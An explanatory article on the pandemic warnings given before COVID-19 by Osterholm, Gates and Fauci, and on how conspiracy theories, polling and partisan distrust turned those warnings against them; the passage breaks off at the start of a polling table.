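# Backlash against the people who warned of a pandemic before COVID-19

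## What the warners said before 2020

COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019 and spread worldwide in early 2020. For years, some doctors, officials and philanthropists had warned publicly that a serious epidemic was coming and that governments were not ready. Three became especially well known. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, chairs a foundation that is among the largest funders of global health. Anthony Fauci directed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases from 1984 until 2022. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist, founded the Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP) at the University of Minnesota.

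All three were warners, meaning people who say publicly, before an event, that it is likely and that preparation for it is inadequate. In 2020 their foresight brought them both praise and backlash. Backlash here means hostility towards a person that grows after an event seems to bear out their warning, and it can range from distrust and accusation to threats and legal action. Both admirers and accusers came to credit the three men with knowing more than they had claimed, and some of their original statements were wrong.

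### The texts

The earliest of the main warnings is Osterholm's *Preparing for the Next Pandemic* (2005), an essay about influenza in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. A Spanish version, Osterholm's *En previsión de la próxima pandemia* (2006), followed. The bird flu strain H5N1 was then spreading through Asian poultry and had infected small clusters of people. Osterholm thought that it or another new strain would sooner or later pass easily from person to person, and that this might happen that night, the next year or ten years later. He applied the death rates of the 1918–19 flu to the population of the mid-2000s and estimated 1.7 million deaths in the United States and 180 to 360 million worldwide.

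Much of the essay describes the disruption a pandemic would cause beyond the illness itself. Governments would close borders but fail to keep the virus out. Trade would stall, and people would avoid schools, cinemas and restaurants, or find them shut. American hospitals had 105,000 ventilators, and an ordinary flu season took up 100,000 of them. Two American companies supplied most of the world's health workers with protective masks, using parts from many countries, so the masks would run out just as transport broke down. Vaccines would make no difference in the first months, and fewer than 500 million people would get one in the first year.

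Osterholm addressed political leaders, from the heads of the G-8 (the seven large industrial democracies and Russia) down to local officials. He wanted a detailed operating plan, drawn up with food suppliers and transport firms as well as hospitals, that could get a population through one to three years of pandemic. He also wanted an international project to make enough flu vaccine for everyone on earth within months of an outbreak. He wrote that a commission like the one on the 11 September 2001 attacks would someday judge how well leaders had prepared when they had "clear warning".

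Osterholm's 2005 essay holds up well on the social and economic effects of a pandemic. Borders closed, masks ran short, and the first vaccine came too late for the first waves. The vaccine still came fast, and Georgetown University's *5 Lessons Dr. Fauci Learned From the COVID-19 Pandemic* records Fauci's remark in 2023 that eleven months was unprecedented. The essay was less accurate on the biology. It warned of a flu pandemic, and it mentioned SARS, the coronavirus that infected some 8,000 people in 2003, only as a preview of what flu would do, but COVID-19 is a coronavirus disease. A flu pandemic did arrive in 2009, but it came from H1N1, began in Mexico and was mild by his standard. COVID-19 also killed far fewer people than he described. The toll stood at nearly seven million in 2023, according to Georgetown University, and even the higher estimates that add uncounted deaths are far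 below his range. Osterholm was still asking for a commission in 2024, when he told the Star Tribune that the 2005 essay would need little more than new dates and names to be relevant again.

He also expected the public to be indifferent at first, then afraid once it was too late to prevent anything, and resentful if officials improvised the rationing of scarce drugs. His list of problems did not include hostility towards the people who had given the warning.

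Twelve years later Osterholm and the writer Mark Olshaker made the case to general readers in the book *Deadliest Enemy* (2017). According to Kelly Pyrek in the trade magazine *Infection Control Today*, its "crisis agenda" ranked flu and drug-resistant microbes first, as the threats with pandemic potential, and coronaviruses second, alongside Ebola, as causes of severe regional outbreaks. Osterholm and Olshaker's main request was a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop a far better flu vaccine, at about $1 billion a year for seven to ten years. The Tyee (2017), a Canadian news site, listed the rest of their nine-point plan, including an international board to oversee gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger properties.

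Accounts differ a little on how closely the book anticipated COVID-19. CIDRAP's *Osterholm plays detective, general in 'Deadliest Enemy' book*, an article from Osterholm's own centre, named SARS and its relative MERS alongside flu and mosquito-borne disease as possible causes of the coming pandemic. Osterholm and Olshaker (2020), in *Chronicle of a Pandemic Foretold*, recalled that they had presented the two coronaviruses as harbingers. But in the same article, written five months into the pandemic, they said COVID-19 was probably not "the Big One", which they still expected to be a flu. Some of Osterholm's more specific forecasts from 2017 had not come true by the time COVID-19 appeared. He had told Pyrek that he was "absolutely certain" MERS would reach the camels of the Horn of Africa, with a devastating outbreak to follow, and that Zika might surge again in the Americas in 2018 or 2019.

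In March 2015, while Ebola was still killing people in West Africa, Gates spoke to a much larger public in a short talk at TED, a conference that puts its lectures online. He said that if anything killed more than ten million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus rather than a war (Gates 2015, *Bill Gates TED Talk Transcript from 2015*). The claim is conditional, so it could be true even if neither disaster happened. He added that the world had been lucky with Ebola, because it does not spread through the air and most people are in bed by the time they are contagious. Another virus might leave its carriers well enough to board a plane, and it might be natural or the work of terrorists. He also showed a model in which an airborne virus like the 1918 flu killed more than 30 million people.

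Gates wanted to prepare for epidemics the way armies prepare for war, with full-time staff, reserves and regular rehearsals. He asked for stronger health systems in poor countries, a reserve corps of medical workers who could use military transport, simulations that he called "germ games", and more research on vaccines and diagnostic tests. He gave no budget but was sure that the cost would be modest compared with the harm a pandemic could do. He added that there was no need to panic.

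Gates's most accurate detail was the carrier who feels well enough to travel, since people without symptoms did spread COVID-19. In March 2020, a clip of the talk spread on Facebook with the claim that he had told the world about "the coronavirus". O'Rourke (2020), in *Bill Gates warned in 2015 that we were unprepared*, checked the speech for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found that he never used the word. She still rated the post "Mostly True" because the epidemic he described sounded so much like the one under way.

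Fauci gave his best-known warning to a smaller audience. On 10 January 2017, ten days before Donald Trump's first inauguration, he delivered the keynote at a Georgetown University forum in Washington on pandemic preparedness under the next president. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Global Health Experts Advise Advance Planning for Inevitable Pandemic* (2017) describes his listeners as students and specialists from universities, government and advocacy groups. Snopes' *Did Fauci Warn Trump in 2017 That a 'Surprise Outbreak' Was Coming?* (2020) quotes his opening, in which he said there was "no question" that the incoming administration would face a challenge from infectious disease, both from illnesses already circulating and from "a surprise outbreak".

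Fauci argued that the new president would face at least one infectious disease threat, because each of the five presidents since 1981 had. The One Health Commission's notes of the event, *Pandemic Preparedness in the Next Administration* (2017), contain his list: HIV/AIDS and dengue under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, West Nile virus and H5N1 under Bill Clinton, anthrax and SARS under George W. Bush, and H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, among others, under Barack Obama. Fauci's main request was for a standing emergency fund. In February 2016 Obama had asked Congress for $1.9 billion to fight Zika, and he had waited until September for the money. Fauci also advised the new administration to involve drug companies early, with public science doing the first and riskiest stages of research.

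Fauci's prediction of an outbreak came true, but almost any outcome would have made it true. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 would arguably have been enough. Snopes likewise noted that he had foreseen an outbreak but had not said that a deadly pandemic would strike the United States. In 2023, Fauci said that the world had been completely unprepared for the succession of variants, each able to evade earlier immunity.

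Speakers at the Georgetown forum insisted that epidemics were a bipartisan concern. Ron Klain, a Democrat who had coordinated Obama's response to Ebola, joked that mosquitoes do not know which party they are biting. Yet Healio's *Trump warned about inevitable infectious disease outbreak* (2017) also quotes him complaining that Trump's conduct over Zika and Ebola was not the leadership the country needed. Fauci spoke about history and budgets, but at an event where others were criticising Trump, whom he hoped to advise.

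### General warnings and specific forecasts

These texts are general warnings. They forecast a kind of event without naming the virus, place or year. A specific forecast includes those details and can be wrong about them, as Osterholm was when he put H5N1 at the top of his list. People made specific forecasts of COVID-19 only once the virus was already spreading. Osterholm and Olshaker cite a memo of 23 February 2020 in which Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, wrote that the disease might infect 100 million Americans and kill one to two million.

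The general warnings rested on how often pandemics had happened before. Osterholm counted ten flu pandemics in 300 years, or about one every thirty years. If pandemics occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is about 12 per cent in a four-year presidential term, 28 per cent in a decade, 39 per cent in the fifteen years from 2005 to 2020, and over 96 per cent in a century. This is why *Deadliest Enemy* could describe a major flu pandemic as improbable in any given decade but close to certain to happen at some unknown date.

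Anyone who knew the history could make that forecast, and many did. In *The Next Pandemic?*, Garrett (2005) wrote that scientists had "long forecast" a flu of this kind, and CIDRAP (2005) reported that *Nature* had published ten articles on the threat that May. Scientific American's *Preparing for a Pandemic* called the next pandemic inevitable. A month before Fauci's speech, Government Executive (2016) wrote that the question for Trump was when he would face a deadly outbreak. Because so many people made the same forecast from the same public record, its coming true is weak evidence that any one of them had special insight, and it can be explained without secret knowledge.

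Warners could still be attacked when they went beyond the general point that others accepted. Garrett herself brought up the swine flu of 1976, a pandemic that experts had feared and that never came. Osterholm told Pyrek that critics had called him alarmist in 2014 for raising the possibility that Ebola might one day spread through the air. Two years earlier, after he published a review on the limits of flu vaccines, some had compared him to Andrew Wakefield, the British doctor who falsely linked the measles vaccine to autism. The attacks he described were over these particular claims, and nobody in his account suspected him of wanting an epidemic.

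### Competence and goodwill

A correct warning can be expected to bring authority, because seeing a danger that others neglected is some evidence of sound judgement. Osterholm's supporters were citing his record well before COVID-19. The CIDRAP article on his book presents his earlier successes as credentials, including his prediction that a single highly infectious MERS patient would shut down a hospital outside Saudi Arabia, which then happened in Seoul. At Georgetown in 2017, Amy Pope, a security adviser in the Obama White House, said that a national message in an outbreak should come from one trusted individual with gravitas, background and credibility, according to the One Health Commission notes. Few people fitted that description better than Fauci, the keynote speaker, and he enjoyed wide public approval in the first months of the pandemic.

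Credibility has more than one part, however. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They traced it to three judgements about the other party: its ability, meaning skill in a particular domain; its benevolence, meaning a wish to do good to the truster apart from any gain; and its integrity, meaning adherence to principles the truster finds acceptable.

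Susan Fiske and Cydney Dupree drew a similar distinction from social psychology in *Gaining Trust as Well as Respect in Communicating to Motivated Audiences about Science Topics* (2014). People judge others on warmth, meaning their apparent intentions, and on competence, meaning their ability to carry those intentions out. When Fiske and Dupree asked American adults online how society views various jobs, scientists rated high on competence and low on warmth, as did lawyers and chief executives. They concluded that scientists had earned respect but not necessarily trust.

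Trust in the warners can be divided into trust in their competence, the belief that they know the subject and judge it well, and trust in their goodwill, which covers both integrity (being honest) and benevolence (wanting what is good for the audience). A correct forecast is evidence only of competence. A well-informed person with bad motives would have made the same prediction from the same three centuries of pandemics, so the arrival of COVID-19 could not show whether a warner had good motives. The forecast is also limited evidence of competence, because knowing that a pandemic will come is a different skill from knowing how long to close schools.

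The warnings also came with requests for money. Osterholm had asked for a billion dollars a year for flu vaccines, Fauci for an emergency fund and close work with drug companies, and Gates for spending on vaccine research, which his foundation already funded on a large scale. When Fiske and Dupree asked a second online sample about climate scientists, they found little distrust overall, but respondents did suspect the scientists of wanting to gain research funding. A sincere expert would have asked for the same things as the warners, so their requests are no sign of bad faith. But the requests could add to the suspicions of a listener who doubted the warners' motives, and nothing in the forecasts could remove those suspicions.

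All three men had warned that a dangerous outbreak was coming and that the world was not ready. By the spring of 2020 they had turned out to be right, but some people still did not trust them.

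## How the warnings were turned into evidence of a plot

Part of that distrust grew out of the warnings themselves. In the first months of 2020, people searched for old statements about pandemics and found many. Some concluded that the speakers had known what was coming because they had arranged it. This is a conspiracy theory, which attributes an event to a powerful group's secret plan even though the available evidence weighs against it.

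An old warning typically became evidence of a plot after someone reposted a clip or headline from before the pandemic, leaving out the occasion and the speaker's reasons. Someone then added a motive, such as selling vaccines, making money or controlling people. After that, people shared the item as proof that the speaker had known about COVID-19 in advance. All of this could happen in a single post, or several people could each contribute a part.

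### The TED talk

By April 2020, Gates's talk of March 2015 had drawn 25 million new views on YouTube, according to The New York Times' *Bill Gates, at Odds With Trump on Virus, Becomes a Right-Wing Target*. The newspaper reported that opponents of vaccination, right-wing commentators and members of QAnon, a movement that believes in a secret cabal of powerful people, had seized on the video as evidence that Gates had planned to use a pandemic to gain control of the global health system. The view count includes Gates's admirers, so it doesn't measure how many people believed the accusation.

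People who watched Gates's talk in 2020 already knew about the pandemic, so they could hear his conditional remark about infectious viruses as a description of COVID-19. His admirers heard it that way too, as the Facebook post that O'Rourke checked for PolitiFact shows. Admirers and accusers both treated a general warning as a specific forecast, and they disagreed only about how he had known.

Accusers could find plenty in Gates's public record from which to construct a motive. *COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter* lists several roots that researchers have proposed for the belief that he helped create COVID-19 to put microchips in people. Besides the TED talk, they include pandemic simulations in 2019, the launch of a digital identity programme, and a patent on a cryptocurrency system that uses data about body activity. The patent's designation contained three sixes, the biblical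 number of the beast. KnowTechie, a technology blog, points to an answer Gates gave on Reddit, which said that "digital certificates" would eventually show who had recovered, been tested recently or received a vaccine. The Gates Foundation had also paid for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on an injectable invisible ink that could record vaccinations in developing countries. News of the ink came out in December 2019, the month the Wuhan outbreak began to show.

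All of these things were real and anyone could look them up, but none of them was a tracking device. A certificate or an ink mark records that a person has had a vaccine. To believe that either was really a chip for tracking people, one has to assume that Gates was lying about what the technology was for.

Gates's fame helped the story spread. Whitney Phillips, an assistant professor at Syracuse University, told The New York Times that he was so well known that he could function as "kind of an abstract boogeyman". The supposed malice seems to have helped as well. Washington State University's *COVID-19 conspiracy theories that spread fastest focused on evil, secrecy* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 Twitter posts about five popular theories, which concerned Gates, 5G phone networks, vaccinations, QAnon and Agenda 21 (a United Nations plan for sustainable development). The most widely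 shared theories stressed malicious purposes and secret actions, and the stories often overlapped. This kind of analysis cannot show that the malice caused the sharing, but it fits the idea that people are more likely to share a clip of a lucky guess when the speaker is presented as a villain.

### The headline about Fauci

Many Twitter users shared an old news article, from January 2017, that quoted Fauci as saying Trump would "no doubt" face a surprise outbreak. WUSA9, a Washington television station, noted in its fact-check *In 2017 Fauci said Trump would face a surprise outbreak* that some people used the article to fuel conspiracy theories, while others called it a coincidence.

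The station's researchers checked the recording of the 37-minute speech. Fauci did say flatly that there would be a surprise outbreak, but the words "no doubt" came later in the sentence and referred to "challenges that their predecessors were faced with". He said that the history of his 32 years as director would show why, and then went through the outbreaks of those years. People who saw only the headline got his conclusion without the outbreaks he had based it on, which was enough, without any falsification, to make his confidence look like inside knowledge.

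"Coincidence" was also a poor description, because Fauci had spent most of the speech giving reasons to expect an outbreak.

### Event 201

Accusers had more to work with in Event 201 than in either speech. It was a tabletop exercise, in which officials and experts talk through an invented emergency. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201*, the centre held it in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. In *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*, written for the university's news site, Pearce (2019) described a scenario in which a virus resembling SARS spread quietly among pig farms in Brazil and then reached every country. Accusers could point out that the exercise featured a coronavirus, that it took place about two months before the first known cases of COVID-19, and that Gates's foundation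 was one of its hosts.

The organisers had not kept the exercise secret. Pearce's article appeared on 6 November 2019, weeks before the public heard of an outbreak in Wuhan. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn't predict the Covid-19 pandemic* found that the media covered the exercise at the time, though not widely, and that the Telegraph appeared to be the only major British outlet to report on it. The thin coverage probably helped the conspiracy theory, because most people first heard of Event 201 after the pandemic had begun and could easily assume it had been hidden from them.

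By late January 2020, stories were circulating that health experts had predicted 65 million deaths from the new virus. Snopes' *Did Health Experts 'Predict' New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* traced them to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's pandemic exercise, whose scenario contained that death toll. The organisers describe even the inputs to their model as fictional, but people repeated the number without saying so. On 24 January, the day after China sealed off Wuhan and before most countries had a confirmed case, the centre issued its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), which said that the team had "explicitly stated that it was not a prediction".

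Apart from the type of virus, the scenario matched COVID-19 poorly. Unlike the fictional virus, COVID-19 did not come from Brazilian pig farms, and its recorded deaths after three years were about a ninth of the fictional total. Pearce also mentions an exercise that Johns Hopkins experts designed in 2001, in which terrorists released smallpox in American shopping malls. No such attack followed. After a pandemic, people tend to notice the exercise that resembled it and overlook those that matched no later event.

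### *Plandemic*

The three old warnings suggested foreknowledge but did little to explain why a doctor like Fauci would want an epidemic. The short film *Plandemic* supplied a motive in May 2020. *The Twitter origins and evolution of the COVID-19 "plandemic" conspiracy theory* (Kearney, Chiang and Massey, 2020) dates the first use of the word "plandemic" on Twitter to 24 January 2020, the day the Johns Hopkins centre denied having predicted the outbreak. Users applied it to contradictory theories, some thinking that the virus did not exist and others that people had made it.

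The 26-minute film, which cost less than $2,000 to make, came out online on 4 May. It consists largely of interviews with Judy Mikovits, a discredited former scientist at the National Cancer Institute. She claimed that Fauci had profited from the HIV/AIDS epidemic and suppressed her research. She also claimed that the coronavirus might have come out of US government research on flu vaccines, and that face masks activated dormant coronavirus particles from flu jabs. Fauci denied her claims about him in a statement to Snopes. YouTube had removed the film by 7 May, and nearly all the other large platforms followed.

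Kearney and colleagues collected tweets containing the word "plandemic" from January until two weeks after the film's release. Their main analysis covered 84,884 original tweets from 51,021 users. They report more than twice as many tweets in the 14 days after the release as in the 100 days before it, but the paper's daily averages do not match its totals, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. The volume fell back to its earlier level within those two weeks.

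The conversation also shifted towards particular people. Likes and retweets rose by 45 per cent for tweets that mentioned Fauci, by 42 per cent for those that mentioned Gates and by 770 per cent for those that mentioned Barack Obama. Tweets about vaccines remained few, even though the film's makers were campaigning against vaccination. Kearney and colleagues concluded that the film had given an existing movement specific people to blame. That is a reasonable reading, but their study compares tweets from before and after the film without a control group, and the early weeks of May 2020 were full of other news about lockdowns and Fauci. Searching for a single word also picks up tweets that mocked the film.

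People kept using the word "plandemic" after interest in the film faded. Scimex's *Hashtag plandemic* summarises a study by Lanier and colleagues (2022) of the hashtags "plandemic" and "scamdemic". More than 40,000 users posted 227,067 original English tweets with these hashtags, and Twitter had suspended one in five of those users by January 2021.

### What an old warning is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much an old warning should count against the person who gave it:

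odds of guilt after the warning = odds of guilt before it × (chance of the warning if guilty ÷ chance of the warning if innocent)

Guilt here means having taken part in a plan to cause the pandemic. Speaking about epidemics was part of Fauci's job. If an innocent person in his post had a 90 per cent chance of giving some warning of this kind before 2020, the warning can multiply the odds of guilt by at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, because a guilty person's chance of giving it cannot exceed 100 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is an assumption, but even at 50 per cent the warning could at most double the odds.

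Even a ratio of 1.1 is generous to the accusers, because it assumes that a plotter would certainly give the warning. Someone secretly planning a pandemic would have good reason to keep quiet about pandemics. If a guilty official had a 50 per cent chance of giving the warning and an innocent one had a 90 per cent chance, the ratio would be about 0.56, and the warning would be evidence of innocence.

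Fauci should be compared with an innocent man who had the same job. Comparing him with an ordinary member of the public makes the accusation look much stronger, because very few people ever warn an audience about a pandemic. If one in 10,000 do, the warning seems to multiply the odds of guilt by as much as 10,000. But the ordinary person differs from a guilty Fauci in job as well as innocence, and the job is enough to explain the warning.

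If there was no plot, Gates was less likely than Fauci to give a talk on epidemics, because nothing obliged a retired software executive to do so, even one who funded vaccines. Event 201, an exercise about a coronavirus held shortly before a coronavirus pandemic, was even less likely. The table applies illustrative guesses to a suspicion that starts at odds of one to a million.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of it if innocent | Most it can multiply the odds of guilt | One to a million becomes, at most |
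|---|---|---|---|
| Official in charge of infectious disease research | 90% | 1.1 | 1 to 900,000 |
| Philanthropist who funds global health | 20% | 5 | 1 to 200,000 |
| Centre that stages a coronavirus exercise in the three months before the outbreak | 5% | 20 | 1 to 50,000 |
| Random member of the public (the mistaken comparison) | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 to 100 |

Event 201 is the strongest of the three cases, which matches how striking it seems, but it is still weak evidence. The figure of 5 per cent is probably too low because it is the chance for one named centre. Many governments and institutes run pandemic exercises, and after the outbreak a person could search all of them for one that fitted. The relevant figure is therefore the chance that any of these exercises would fit, which is a good deal higher.

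A collection of clips can feel overwhelming even when each clip is weak evidence. If each of ten warnings from one official multiplied the odds of guilt by 1.1, together they would multiply the odds by less than three. The true figure is probably lower, because this calculation assumes the warnings are independent, and someone who has given one talk about pandemics is likely to be invited to give more.

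Accusers also misjudged the likelihood of the outbreak Fauci had predicted. One way to estimate it is from how often the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a "public health emergency of international concern", which it can do when an outbreak threatens several countries. It did so four times from 2009 to 2016, for swine flu in 2009, polio and Ebola in 2014, and Zika in 2016. That is an average of two per four-year presidential term. If emergencies arise independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in a term is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent.

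The estimate depends on what one counts. The eight years begin with a year that had an emergency, which pushes the rate up, and polio is too old a disease to be much of a surprise. Leaving out polio and starting in mid-2007, when the rules on such declarations came into force, gives three emergencies in nine and a half years and lowers the chance to about 72 per cent. The estimate also covers emergencies anywhere in the world, most of which need not affect the United States badly. Trump's first term brought two declarations, as many as the simple rate would suggest. The first was for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in July 2019, and the second was for COVID-19 in January 2020.

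Someone who takes "surprise outbreak" to mean COVID-19 will think Fauci's forecast was much bolder than it was. On Osterholm's count, the chance of a pandemic in a four-year term is about 12 per cent, which is low but not nearly low enough to suggest a plot. Many people may have put it lower. In May 2020 the polling company YouGov found that 52 per cent of Republicans believed the pandemic was something nobody had thought could happen. A person who believes that would find it very odd to see someone on film saying it could. The published figures do not show how far these respondents overlapped with those who suspected Gates, so a link between the two beliefs is only plausible.

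### Why people drew the inference

Hardly anyone works out the odds before sharing a video. Psychologists have studied several habits of thought that could lead people to suspect a plot instead, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

People tend to look for a big cause behind a big event. Leman and Cinnirella, in *A major event has a major cause*, gave each of 64 participants one of four versions of a news story in which an assassin killed, or tried to kill, an imaginary president, and asked them to judge how likely various statements about it were. They interpreted the answers as evidence that people use the rule of thumb in the title. Van Prooijen and Van Dijk (2014), in *When consequence size predicts belief in conspiracy theories*, ran five studies on the same idea. In two of them, participants read about an opposition leader in an African country who had been in a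 car crash. Those who read that he had died believed more strongly in a conspiracy than those who read that he had survived. The crash was the same in both versions, so the participants must have reasoned from the size of the loss to its cause.

Natasha Dore, who studied conspiracy beliefs with the psychologist Andy Vonasch, gives COVID-19 as an example of a huge event with a small official explanation, a market in Wuhan. Whether the virus came from the market or a laboratory remains in dispute. In two of their experiments with invented events, people were more likely to believe a conspiracy theory when the official cause was small, because they did not believe that cause. The most popular conspiracy theories on Reddit showed the same pattern.

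A related idea is that some people are quick to see intention behind events. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) asked participants about actions that could be read as deliberate or accidental. In two studies, those who more often chose the deliberate reading were also more likely to believe conspiracy theories. So were people who tended to attribute human qualities to non-human things. The researchers had expected the bias towards seeing intention to explain this second link, but it did not. *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, a philosophical paper on delusions and conspiracy theories, notes that not all studies find a correlation between the bias itself and conspiracy belief, so the bias is best regarded as a possible contributor.

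Seeing patterns may matter more, although cause and effect run in both directions. *Connecting the dots* reports an experiment in which some participants received material supporting a conspiracy theory and others received material against it. The first group saw more patterns in world events, with an average score of 4.73 against 4.36, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The correlations were larger than this effect. Seeing patterns in world events correlated at 0.36 with belief in existing conspiracy theories and at 0.43 with belief in one that the researchers had made up. Someone who already believes that Gates was plotting may therefore be slightly more likely to connect his talk with a patent and an exercise, and each new connection can make the plot seem more believable.

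Such a person may not mind that the claims conflict. *Still very much dead and alive* (August 2026) examined whether people give consistent probabilities to explanations that rule each other out, as "the virus is a hoax" and "they made the virus" do. Many participants broke the rules of probability slightly, and those more inclined to believe conspiracy theories broke them by more. The effect held when the researchers pooled nine samples (coefficient 0.36, interval 0.22 to 0.49).

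These studies concern events and contain little about the person who announces them. The research closest to the warners' situation is *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019), which reports eleven experiments on how people regard an innocent bearer of bad news. Warren (2019) describes the designs in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality*. In the first experiment, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether the participant won $2, then handed it to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did, although she had only read out the number. In another experiment, participants imagined a hospital visit at which one nurse gave them the result of a skin biopsy and another arranged the next appointment. Bad news made them like the first nurse less but did not change how they saw the second.

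Participants disliked the messenger more when the bad news was surprising or seemed to make no sense. Those who imagined a three-hour flight delay judged the airline employee who announced it more harshly if another plane had taken their departure slot than if flights were leaving in their normal order. John and colleagues think people try to make sense of chance by finding someone nearby who might have wanted the outcome. In one experiment, participants bet on whether the next day's main headline in The Wall Street Journal would have an odd or even number of words. Those who lost tended to think the researcher who told them the result had hoped they would lose.

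That last result is the closest laboratory parallel to the accusations against Fauci. For months he gave television viewers bad news that most had not expected, and some decided that he had wanted it. The parallel is limited because the stakes in these experiments were a couple of dollars or an imagined delay, and the participants who lost did not conclude that the researcher had rigged the outcome. The messengers also spoke after the event, whereas Gates and Fauci had spoken years before and had asked for money and new programmes. The experiments help explain why people would dislike a warner and suspect his motives, but they cannot explain why anyone would believe in a plot to commit mass murder.

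Participants disliked the messenger less when they knew he meant well. Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News*, a blog post on the same experiments, explains that participants thought better of a research assistant who stood to win money if they won. Expressions of sympathy or apology did not have this effect. It seems that people need to see a messenger's good intentions in what he stands to gain. Gates had given large sums to vaccine research and said he wanted to save lives, but a suspicious viewer had no equally simple way to check what Gates stood to gain.

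### How many people believed it

The best-known measure of these beliefs is a survey that YouGov carried out for Yahoo News on 20 and 21 May 2020. YouGov asked 1,640 American adults about the claim that Gates wanted to use a mass COVID-19 vaccination campaign to implant microchips in people and track them with a digital ID. The claim seems to have started on Facebook. FlowingData's *Based on poll, a lot of people think Bill Gates is plotting* (2020) reports that, nationally, 40 per cent called the claim false and 32 per cent were unsure, which leaves 28 per cent who said it was true.

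The Star (2020) reported that 44 per cent of Republicans thought the claim true and 26 per cent thought it false, compared with 19 and 52 per cent of Democrats. About 30 per cent in each party had no firm view. Half of those whose main source of television news was Fox News believed the claim, as Mediaite's *Bill Gates, Bioweapons, and Bad Data* also reported. Gates and Trump had begun to quarrel over the pandemic by then, so some Republicans may have been taking sides as much as reporting a belief about microchips.

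The 28 per cent is uncertain for other reasons too. YouGov drew its respondents from a panel of volunteers and weighted the answers to match the population, with a margin of error of about three points for the whole sample and a larger one for each party. The question described the plot in full, and some people who had never heard of it may have said "true" because they disliked Gates. On the statistics site FlowingData, the author found the result so hard to believe that he half-jokingly asked for a study to discredit internet polls. Yet even if a third of those who said "true" did not mean it, nearly one American adult in five would still have believed the story.

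The survey also took place before any COVID-19 vaccine existed, so it cannot show whether people still believed the microchip claim once they had to decide about getting vaccinated, or once friends and relatives had received the vaccine without incident.

### Corrections and repeats

Fact-checkers responded quickly, but the old clips were awkward to rate because the quotations were mostly genuine. WUSA9's answer to whether Fauci had said in 2017 that Trump would face a surprise outbreak began with "Yes", and PolitiFact rated the post that praised Gates "Mostly True". The conclusion people drew from the quotations was false, but a true-or-false verdict is badly suited to correcting an inference, because readers who stopped at the verdict learned only that the warning was real.

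The effect of removing posts is unclear. Facebook had taken down the microchip claim before the May survey, in which 44 per cent of Republicans still believed it. Tweets about *Plandemic* declined within two weeks of its release, after the platforms had removed the film, but Kearney and colleagues could not tell whether removal, fact-checking or boredom was responsible. They also found that the share of tweets with links or other media rose from 20 to 56 per cent after the release, possibly because people were sharing copies of a film they could no longer find on YouTube. A 75-minute sequel attracted much less attention in August 2020. The platforms had acted in advance this time, which suggests that speed matters, though sequels often attract less attention anyway.

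*Analyzing Misinformation and Disinformation*, a study of Swiss media, reproduces a September 2020 news report in which Gates responded to the accusations. He said he was surprised to find himself in these theories, and found it ironic that people blamed him for the pandemic after he had urged the world to prepare for one. But people who distrusted him could accept that he had given those warnings and treat them as evidence of his guilt.

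A similar accusation appeared in 2021, based on different footage. One America News, a right-wing television channel, broadcast what it called newly uncovered video of Fauci and Rick Bright, another federal health official, at a panel in October 2019. Miller (2021), in *Video Does NOT Unmask Fauci Plot*, showed that the recording had been on the website of the public affairs channel C-SPAN since 29 October 2019. The two men had discussed a universal flu vaccine, which would protect against every strain of flu. A caption on the broadcast described this as a plan to "enforce universal vaccines". Bright had also said that people might one day vaccinate themselves at home against a distant virus, and he gave a bird flu from China as an example. The caption presented this bird flu as a virus that the officials intended to use.

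The reporter found the discussion "suspiciously prescient". Miller replied that virologists and presidents had been saying the same thing for more than fifteen years, and that health officials are paid to predict outbreaks. His organisation, Lead Stories, had already debunked other claims about the same recording in October 2021. A month later, the recording was circulating again with new claims.

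Later preparations for pandemics have met the same suspicion. Since 2018 the WHO has used the name "Disease X" for an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious epidemic. When the World Economic Forum held a session on Disease X at its Davos meeting in January 2024, some commentators and social media users took it as a sign that the organisers were planning the next pandemic. Because the name covers any unknown pathogen, almost any new virus that causes a pandemic will seem to confirm their suspicion.

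## How trust in the warners split by party

By May 2020, Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to believe the microchip story about Gates. But only a few weeks earlier, most Republicans had trusted Fauci. When YouGov asked Americans that spring whose medical advice on the coronavirus they trusted, Fauci and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, were the only sources on its list that majorities in both parties trusted. 14 per cent of Republicans distrusted Fauci's advice. Republicans trusted Trump and his vice-president, Mike Pence, even more, so Fauci's standing with them was at risk if he and Trump fell out.

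What followed was polarization, a widening of the gap between the views of supporters of different parties.

### Fauci in the polls

Tracing how each party saw Fauci requires results from several pollsters. The best early figures come from KFF, a health policy research organisation that telephones a random sample of adults. KFF's *Most Americans Worry Political Pressure Will Lead to Premature Approval* (2020) reports that the share of Republicans who trusted Fauci at least a fair amount for information about the coronavirus fell from 77 per cent in April to 48 per cent at the start of September. The Democratic share rose from 80 to 86 per cent over the same months, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC and Fauci have suffered big losses in public trust* (2020). From December 2020, KFF asked instead about trust in information on COVID-19 vaccines.

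Two other pollsters cover the later period. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Confidence Declines in CDC and Dr. Anthony Fauci* (2022) uses a standing panel at the University of Pennsylvania and counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. Rasmussen Reports (2021) asked likely voters whether they viewed Fauci favourably, a less specific question than whether they trusted his advice.

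| Date | Pollster and question | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
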